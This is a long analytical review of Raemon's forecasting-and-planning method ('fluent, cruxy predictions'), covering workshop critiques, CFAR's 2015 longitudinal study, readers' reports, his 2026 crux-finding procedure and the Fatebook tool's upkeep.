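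Raemon replied that the puzzles took up only the first day. People then applied the same skills to their lives and jobs, with some kind of feedback at each stage. For example, they predicted how an hour of work would go and whether they would still be using a skill in six months. Back at work, they were supposed to predict whether a particular new strategy would work and learn when such strategies help. He accepted that none of these checks was perfect. People can use them to learn which strategies work, but not to separate the effect of the workshop from that of a few months of ordinary experience.

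Commenters on the 2023 proposal had raised the broader problem that psychologists have found little evidence of transfer between distant skills. Someone had reviewed the research for Raemon and found a few things that seemed to work, but hardly any good experiments on the kind of training he had in mind. Raemon argued that he didn't need universal transfer. Learning arithmetic doesn't make a person better at unrelated skills, but they can use it wherever it applies if they also learn to recognize where that is. He thought that considering more than one hypothesis, or noticing that one is avoiding an inconvenient thought, was similarly useful across many fields.

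Someone making cruxy predictions can ask "What would I see if this plan were failing?" about a game or a research agenda. Arithmetic gives the right answer in any subject, but a person will answer this question much better if they know the subject. They might therefore carry the habit of asking it from games into research without being as well calibrated there.

Even if some skills transfer, it may be more efficient to practise on the job. One commenter couldn't think of anyone who had become the best in their field by learning general thinking skills first. Another had mostly stopped going to the weight room because he preferred to keep his strength by doing things that required it, and he treated thinking the same way. He accepted that separate training makes sense for people whose work gives poor feedback. These are the people Raemon most wants to help.

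Raemon asked critics whether they really thought the right amount of time to spend practising was zero. That is a fair question for someone who never reflects on their thinking, but the second commenter already reflected on theirs at work. After a year of workshops, Raemon had moved some way towards the commenter's view. He now mainly wanted to make people fluent enough to use the skills in their day jobs, where the benefits would make up for the time spent practising.

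### Guessing what the game's designer did

A commenter on the first workshop had a more specific complaint about *Luck Be a Landlord*. Raemon wanted players to estimate things like how likely a new card was to combine well with others. But the designer chose those numbers based on what seemed fun and what similar games do, so an experienced player can do well by "reading the designer's mind". The commenter had often gained an advantage by assuming that designers overvalue critical hits, which are flashy, and undervalue healing. They expected the winner of a tournament for first-time players to be whoever knew the most tricks like these, which are little use outside games.

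Raemon agreed that many of the skills were specific to games. He cared more about whether people made predictions at all, worked out what was strategically relevant, and found a way to compare their options. An estimate could be badly wrong and still lead to the right choice, and a player who lost could still learn something about their own thinking. He had people play each game only once because newcomers have to spell out their assumptions, while people who have played a few rounds know roughly what to expect. When participants had to compare two research agendas the next day, they would have at least some practice comparing options.

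The commenter thought that playing only once made the problem worse, because repeated play lets people learn the numbers by observation instead of guessing at the designer's intentions. They also thought switching between games wouldn't help much, since the same tricks work in many genres. They suggested games with fully known rules, or with abstract themes that give fewer hints.

Both of them seem to be right about different skills. A game can probably teach people the habit of stopping to predict, regardless of who chose its numbers. It is much worse as calibration practice, because a player's good record might only show that they understand game designers. Raemon had already said that the simplest improvement to the workshop would be to drop the estimation exercise in *Luck Be a Landlord*, unless he found a better way to build on it.

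### Whether feedback harms early-stage science

The commenter who thought the 2023 proposal could harm young sciences gave the example of Darwin. When Darwin boarded the *Beagle*, he assumed, like nearly every other naturalist, that species were permanent. He made predictions on the voyage, for instance about rock formations he was about to visit, and these may have made him a better observer. But the commenter couldn't see what feedback would have led Darwin to the idea that species change, which hadn't occurred to him.

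On this view, the hard part of early science is staying confused for years, often without being able to explain the confusion. A researcher who feels obliged to have clear feedback may replace the confusion with the nearest well-defined question, or move to a field where progress is easier to see. The commenter thought alignment was at this stage, since researchers haven't agreed on what "agency" or "deception" means. Adam Scholl made a similar point in another discussion. He found it hard to imagine Darwin, Carnot or Shannon saying that their work depended much on immediate feedback, and asked a research programme whether it would have admitted them.

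Raemon answered that he was proposing a way to train researchers, and that they shouldn't choose their research by how much feedback it gives. He thought that alignment researchers were already drifting towards machine-learning work with clear results and away from the harder problems. Their other option was to follow their curiosity for months or years and hope they had good taste. He wanted to help people invent better feedback for vague problems without losing what was important about them. He admitted this was hard, but thought it was no harder than solving alignment.

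One critic replied that most people they had seen practising with tight feedback worked on trivial problems, such as simple video games, and suspected a connection. They conceded that Michael Faraday had excellent feedback from his experiments and was also very good at finding the next question.

Raemon had said in that discussion that he would probably give up if six months of work didn't produce much better exercises than the *Thinking Physics* puzzles. The October 2024 workshop still used those puzzles, though participants also spent a significant part of it on their real plans.

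The objection applies to cruxy predictions in particular, because operationalizing a question means making it precise. Some of Raemon's techniques reduce the danger. For example, a researcher can predict whether, in a year, she will think a line of inquiry was clearly worth pursuing, without defining her concepts. But a run of low forecasts could still persuade her to drop an idea that needed five years. In his first year aboard the *Beagle*, Darwin could not have listed his later theory among the possible outcomes, so his forecasts would not have shown what the voyage was worth.

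### The missing trial and CFAR's 2015 study

Nobody has run a randomized trial of the workshops. Raemon noted that people objected both that he hadn't run one and that a proper one would cost too much for the plan to be any good. He still considered a trial the right thing to aspire to, but it would only show what works on average for some group of people. He thought most people's real crux was whether the training would help them in their own jobs, so he concentrated on helping participants track that.

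This is reasonable for someone who has already taken the workshop. But someone deciding whether to give up a weekend for it has no results of their own to track, so an average would be very useful to them. It would also correct for the main weakness of tracking one's own progress, which is that people can't see how they would have done without the training.

The small sample is a more serious obstacle. If Raemon had randomly assigned half of about 24 people to the workshop and compared them with the rest, the effect would have had to be about 1.2 standard deviations for him to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That would be a very large effect for a short course.

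CFAR's experience gives some idea of what to expect. For *2015 Longitudinal Study*, Keys surveyed people shortly before they attended a four-day CFAR workshop and again about a year later. Of the 196 who completed the first survey, 135 completed the second. CFAR had run a small randomized trial in 2012, but this study had no control group, because CFAR would have had to find people who wanted to attend and then keep them away for a year.

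The largest improvement, 0.45 standard deviations, was in how people said they approached projects, such as planning specific tasks and anticipating obstacles. That is enough to move an average participant to about the 67th percentile of the original group. A simple randomized trial would need about 160 people to detect an effect of that size reliably. Participants also reported being more satisfied with their work and less stuck in life, but their incomes and working hours didn't change.

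Keys considered other explanations for the improvement. People who hadn't benefited might have ignored the second survey, so CFAR followed up with non-respondents from the two latest workshops until 88% had answered. The average improvement for those workshops matched that of the full sample. Participants who took the second survey after 15 months hadn't improved more than those who took it after six, as would be expected if they were simply getting better with time. People might also sign up when life is going unusually badly and then recover anyway. Keys had little evidence on this beyond a poll of CFAR staff, who thought on average that participants arrived at a slightly better time than usual.

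These checks make it more likely that the workshops had some effect, but nearly all the measures were self-reports. Keys warned that the result for projects deserved less trust than other results of similar size. The workshop taught people that anticipating obstacles is good, so they may have become more inclined to say that they do it.

The survey also tested calibration, which matters most for Raemon's method. Half the participants answered the calibration questions before the workshop and half afterwards, so that nobody could improve just by seeing the same questions twice. This left too little data. The test didn't find significant miscalibration even in the two halves combined, so it had no real chance of detecting an improvement.

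Raemon's workshop participants could produce better data just by using the method. If enough of them kept recording predictions in Fatebook for a year, their records could show whether their calibration had improved. To find out whether their plans had also improved, someone would have to compare the participants with similar people who hadn't taken the workshop.

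## What users and Raemon reported, and the 2026 revision

In the comments under Raemon's July 2024 post, a handful of readers described trying the method. They had chosen to read a long post about forecasting and comment on it, so they were probably keener than most readers.

### Readers' reports

The most encouraging report came from someone doing a research project at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. They made four forecasts about the project's output and impact, and realised that some outcomes they had expected were less likely than they had felt, unless they actively worked towards them. The forecasts were useful before any of them had resolved, as Raemon had said they usually would be. The researcher didn't say whether they went on to work differently or whether the project turned out better.

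Another reader recognised their own habits in the post. They had mostly forecast events in the outside world, starting from whatever was easy to observe, and often felt vaguely neutral about how a project would go. They wrote several forecasts on the spot and found it "cognitively heavy and not fluent at all". A couple of the forecasts were about whether they would think going to an event had clearly been worth it. These soon resolved, and the reader found the results useful, but they dropped the practice after some changes in their life.

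When the reader came back to the subject, they had more to gain from planning well, but they doubted that the method would help. They already spent a lot of time turning vague questions into concrete ones, and explicit predictions might add a lot of friction for little benefit. They logged a forecast that a week's trial would leave them excited about continuing, and didn't give it a high probability. Fatebook can't do much about this friction, because it makes predictions faster to record, and the reader had trouble thinking of them.

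A third reader had been on Fatebook since early 2024. When they reached Raemon's request to make some predictions, they installed the Firefox extension and pasted two into a comment. They gave a 65% chance that they would finish reading the post within two weeks, and 75% that they would find a goal where they could combine planning with forecasting. The first forecast is easy to check, but it is hard to see what decision depends on it. Still, Raemon tells beginners to predict as much as they can before worrying about cruxes, so this is a reasonable start.

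### How the post's own forecasts turned out

Raemon forecast a 65% chance that one to three people would comment within a week that the post had led them to get a Fatebook account. This probably came true, as at least one reader said it had led them to get one.

The 50% forecast, that one or two people would use the browser extension to paste a prediction into a comment, is harder to judge. The Firefox user clearly did this, the reader who later dropped the habit also posted forecasts, and someone else answered "I did" to Raemon's invitation to install the extension and make some predictions. If all three used it within the week, the forecast was too low.

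The 10% forecast was that by July 2026, a post by someone other than Raemon, with at least 100 karma, would link approvingly to *Fluent, Cruxy Predictions*. By spring 2026, three posts with that much karma linked to it, but Raemon had written all of them. The forecast could come true only if someone else published one in the few months left before the deadline.

If the 65% forecast came true and the 10% one didn't, the three have an average Brier score of about 0.13, whichever way the 50% forecast went. That is a good score, but three forecasts are far too few to judge calibration. The 10% forecast matters more because it was about his main reason for writing, that other people might build new techniques on the post. His test for this, a link from a popular post, is demanding because people can use an idea without linking to it.

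### Whether predicting failure makes it more likely

One commenter worried that forecasts about things under your own control could be self-fulfilling. If you expect to fail at something, you may try less hard without noticing. That lowers your chance of success, so your next forecast is lower and you try even less. The commenter thought this would probably be a minor problem for people with enough training and experience.

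The method has a partial answer, because a poor forecast is supposed to make the planner change the plan. Suppose the researcher considering building a software tool gives a 30% chance that anyone next door will use it. That is her estimate if she keeps her current plan. She can spend a day watching how the team works, redesign the tool and forecast again, or she can switch to another project. The MATS reader understood their low forecasts this way, as the odds without extra effort.

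However, pessimism doesn't always lead people to act. In the experiments by Gandhi and colleagues, imagining failure made people less confident but no more likely to do anything about it. The danger is probably greatest for someone with only one plan, who can respond to a low number only by trying harder or losing heart. This is another reason to have at least two plans, as Raemon insists.

*Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020), a philosophy paper, gives an example of how predicting one's own behaviour can go wrong. A friend who has come into some money predicts that he will gamble it away. He agrees that there are better uses for it, and says that anyone who knows him would predict the same. He may well be right, but he is treating his own behaviour "as if it were merely something to speculate about" when it is up to him. Many of Raemon's forecasts are about his own behaviour,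 such as whether he will still be using a technique in six months. If he thinks that is unlikely, he still has to decide whether he wants to use it.

Raemon described a related difficulty in a review posted under *Introducing Fatebook*, the tool's launch announcement. He wrote that he sometimes believes in a project "in a loopy way". He is the one driving it, and he finds it hard to be objective while he feels confident. He wanted to be able to tag a forecast with a feeling like this when he didn't yet have a number for it.

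Excessive optimism may be the more common problem, at least among the people Raemon teaches. In *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and Cope*, he describes an exercise in which three junior alignment researchers each made a plan, estimated how likely it was to work, and tried it, three times over. Their estimates stayed at about 70%, except that one researcher went down to 60% after a failure. All nine plans failed. If the estimates had been well calibrated and the attempts independent, nine failures would have happened less than once in 10,000 times. A later group that included more experienced and more pessimistic people seemed to do better.

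More pessimistic forecasts would have been more accurate for these researchers and might have led them to check their plans. But they were working on a short exercise, where discouragement has little time to build up. Discouragement could matter more in a year-long project that depends on morale.

### Raemon's updates from autumn 2024 to early 2025

In September 2024, two months after the post, Raemon listed the seven skills that had proved most general in his practice and at work, in *Skills from a year of Purposeful Rationality Practice*. They include taking breaks, being patient, working backwards from the goal, and having several plans, but not forecasting. Explicit predictions appear only in a tip for learning what real understanding feels like, where he suggests predicting whether you have solved an exercise before looking up the answer, or describing in words how sure you feel. Two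 of the seven skills, asking what the goal is and having several plans, are also the first two steps of the routine in which he uses cruxy predictions.

That autumn he was more positive about the forecasts themselves. The first ones he had made in this style, in the spring, were coming due. Many were about whether he would have recently used one of the techniques he was inventing, including cruxy predictions, and he had given most of them a fairly low chance. He had in fact used nearly his whole toolkit in the previous week.

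Raemon gave one example in the discussion under *Reflections on the Metastrategies Workshop*. Six months earlier, he had put a 10% chance on the forecast that he would suggest to a Lightcone employee that they make multiple plans and pick the best, during the week before the forecast came due. He made that suggestion several times that week.

These results are weak evidence against the worry about self-fulfilling pessimism, since Raemon had expected to drop the techniques and was still using them. They also suggest that he was underconfident about his own habits, but he mentioned only some of the forecasts, so they don't show how well calibrated he was overall. They are little evidence of whether the techniques worked, because he could make the 10% event happen just by offering advice, whether or not anyone took it.

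Raemon had also forecast whether the Lightcone team would be using his tools within a year. He wasn't optimistic, so he imagined that it had become overwhelmingly obvious the tools would help, and asked what else he would have seen along the way. This gave him specific things to do, such as mentioning the tools more often in ways that felt helpful instead of overbearing. His colleagues told him that some of his prompts got them unstuck, but he didn't yet know whether this would lead to any major improvement.

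By then he was asking himself several times a day whether he was working on the most important part of a problem. He said there was pretty clearly often something more important to do, which he wouldn't have noticed by default. He also asked what his cruxes were for an approach, and whether they would cut the remaining possibilities in half. If not, he tried to get closer to an even split or to find an experiment that would give an answer sooner.

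This is a good rule for working out which of several explanations is true. A yes-or-no question gives one bit of information on average if the answers are equally likely, and only about 0.47 bits if one of them has a 90% chance. The rule is less reliable for choosing between plans, because even when the answers are equally likely, knowing the answer helps little if the wrong plan would be only slightly worse than the right one.

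The practice was giving Raemon headaches from what he called overthinking, and he had started resting more in the middle of the day. He aimed to double Lightcone's productivity within 12 months, using these techniques and automation with language models, and wanted the improvement to be obvious to outsiders. He didn't know whether he would succeed, and said he would be interested in betting on it.

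In early 2025 Raemon put more emphasis on making the skills short. Many have a thorough version that takes about an hour, which people usually won't do, so he thought it important to reduce each one to five minutes or even 30 seconds. He also recommended going through a written list of planning questions every morning, very quickly on days when it isn't much needed, to maintain the habit for days when it is.

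### His review about a year later

When Raemon reviewed the post about a year after it came out, he still believed that predictions are better when they concern something that would change a decision, and that otherwise they are more like "a random hobby". He also still believed that being fluent at predicting is far better than not being fluent, but he was no longer sure that becoming fluent was worth the effort.

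When Raemon began writing the review, he shrugged sadly and thought that he hadn't really turned the habit into a clearly useful skill. Then he noticed he was using it on a current project, where he had been doing one obvious task after another without asking whether anyone would use the result in a year. He realised that by default no one would. He asked what would happen along the way if people did end up using it, and made some more specific predictions.

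This is a fair example of the method working, though he might not have asked the question that day if he hadn't been reviewing a post about it. He also wondered whether he was only showing that Murphyjitsu is useful. He had imagined the project failing and looked for what would need to change, which a planner can do without Fatebook. His example supports asking about the distant outcome, which the method adds to Murphyjitsu, but not the method's other addition, learning from a written record.

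The review also describes a practical obstacle to learning from a record of predictions. Raemon leaves out the background so that he can write predictions quickly. By the time a long-term prediction comes due, he may not remember why he cared about it, and so can't tell whether it came true in the way that mattered. For instance, the researcher may have predicted that two people would ask for her tool. A year later, she might see that two did, but not remember that she had wanted to know whether anyone outside her own group would want it.

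He thought a language model might write the missing background from whatever the user had been working on, so that people wouldn't have to learn another skill. He gave a 20% chance that a year later he would have found such a summary useful within the previous two weeks. He also tried this on the review itself and found the summary no better than pasting in the whole review. A model could probably summarize a planner's notes well, but it would miss any reasons she hadn't written down.

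### Finding the crux first

Raemon told the reader who had dropped the habit that their comment had made him realise finding cruxes needed its own post, because it was a necessary part of the method and the part most likely to help immediately. He published that post in February 2026.

He wanted something like the feedback that his colleague Jacob used to get from running a company that sold covid research to governments. Every day brought bad news, such as a contractor who had missed a deadline or an agency that had suddenly pulled out. At Lightcone, Raemon could work for years on website features or events without learning whether they helped. He therefore tries to imagine the bad news in advance. The procedure has seven steps:

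1. **Get alternatives.** Assume that the current plan definitely won't work, and ask what you would do instead. The answer doesn't have to be justifiable, but it has to be something you would really do. Raemon aims for three alternatives, including one that is quite different. If he is stuck in the details of a project, he might try another approach to it, ask his boss what he should be working on, or take a break.
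2. **Try a lot of questions.** Would I still do this if I knew that nobody would use it, or that it would cost ten times as much as I vaguely imagine? What would have to go magically well for the alternative to be better, and is there a less magical version I could do? He also has milder questions, such as which plan is more urgent and which would give feedback sooner.
3. **Find units.** "Will this make the task less annoying?" becomes a question about how often the task comes up, how long it takes, and how many more times he would do it if it were painless.
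4. **Look for the threshold.** Start with extreme values and narrow the range until the decision is no longer obvious.
5. **Check your intuition.** Ask what number you actually expect.
6. **Get more information.** Look something up, talk to people or ask a language model.
7. **Decide, and watch for early signs that you were wrong.** These include a vague unease as well as news from outside.

The threshold step is the main addition to the 2024 method. In one of his examples, Raemon expects plan A to take a month and roughly work. He probably wouldn't do it if he knew it would take a year. He then considers six months, and then three, where the answer may start to depend on how good plan B is. The threshold is therefore around three months, so he needs to find out whether the plan could take longer than that. Whether it takes three weeks or five hardly matters.

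A planner could turn this into a forecast. If she gives a 5% chance that plan A will take longer than three months, she can probably start, but if she gives 50%, she should look properly at plan B first. The 2024 prompts help people find the right thing to predict but not the number to put in the prediction, which the threshold provides. The threshold is also a quick way to estimate the break-even point that a decision analyst would calculate from payoffs.

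The threshold can be approximate. Raemon might be willing to pay more than $10 for the result of plan A but not $10,000, and then narrow this down to between $50 and $500. If the plan would take $20 or $2,000 worth of his time, he can decide at once. He needs to think harder only if the amount falls inside the range.

Some thresholds are hard to express in a single unit. Raemon wouldn't build a LessWrong feature that nobody would use, and he might well build one for 20,000 people. With 100 users, his decision could depend on who they are. He says it is sometimes worth building something for ten heavy users, if they are really good ones. The planner then has to go back and find a better unit than a head count.

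The procedure still depends on the intuitive estimate in step 5, and people often misjudge how long their own work will take, as the students in CFAR's *Murphyjitsu* chapter did with their theses. Someone whose "one-month" plans usually take three would be right at the threshold in Raemon's example, but she wouldn't know it without a record of her past forecasts.

### Why logging became optional

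Raemon now tells people to concentrate on finding cruxes and to operationalize them only as far as it helps them think in the moment. He divides the method into three steps, each with its own difficulties: finding what would change the decision, turning it into something observable, and logging a prediction. Most of the immediate value comes from finding the crux, and a little comes from making it more concrete. The extra work of making a prediction that Fatebook can score helps only in the long term. He thinks the 2024 post asked people to learn about two and a half complex skills at once, and that Double Crux had the same fault.

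Raemon has noticed that people often enjoy Fatebook for a couple of weeks and then stop. He thinks an occasional period of heavy use is worthwhile, and tells people not to worry much about losing the habit of using it in between, but to worry about losing the habit of looking for cruxes.

The readers' reports fit this advice. The MATS researcher benefited before any predictions resolved, and the reader who gave up had found making them hard work. Teaching one skill before adding others also seems sensible. But the only evidence for the change is Raemon's own experience and a few comments, and nobody has compared people who log their predictions with people who only look for cruxes.

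The change also drops part of the original argument, that daily use would make people calibrated in their own field. Five predictions a day for two weeks would produce 70 forecasts, enough to reveal a large bias. But most would have to be about the next few days or weeks, so they might be weak evidence of how well someone predicts a year-long project. Someone who never logs predictions has to rely on memory, and people can easily misremember having been less sure of a plan that failed.

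### Fatebook's upkeep

Raemon called Fatebook a "game changer" and donated $1,000 to Sage, the charity that makes it. He also started building a more detailed calibration view for heavy users. Another reviewer on LessWrong wrote that it was becoming as much of a reflex as Google Search, and that they would be sad to go back to the online form they had used before. So some people keep the habit for a long time, though reviews mostly come from those who still use the tool.

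One of Fatebook's developers told Raemon that they liked nearly all of his suggestions but weren't spending much time on Fatebook because they were busy with other projects. Sage Future, the charity behind Fatebook, still lists it beside AI Digest, which explains what AI systems can do, and a site for practising estimates. In an undated funding request on Manifund, a site where projects look for donors, Sage said it had received $1.1 million from Open Philanthropy. It also said that one of the most likely ways the project could fail was by not attracting more users, both in general and among high-impact teams.

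Users can make some improvements to Fatebook themselves, because its code is open source and other programs can connect to it. One user, who found the mobile site clunky and the email reminders unsatisfactory, spent two weeks building an Android app with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to *New (Unofficial) Fatebook Android App*, the app is meant to let people record a prediction within 15 seconds of thinking of it, and it sends a daily reminder to make one.
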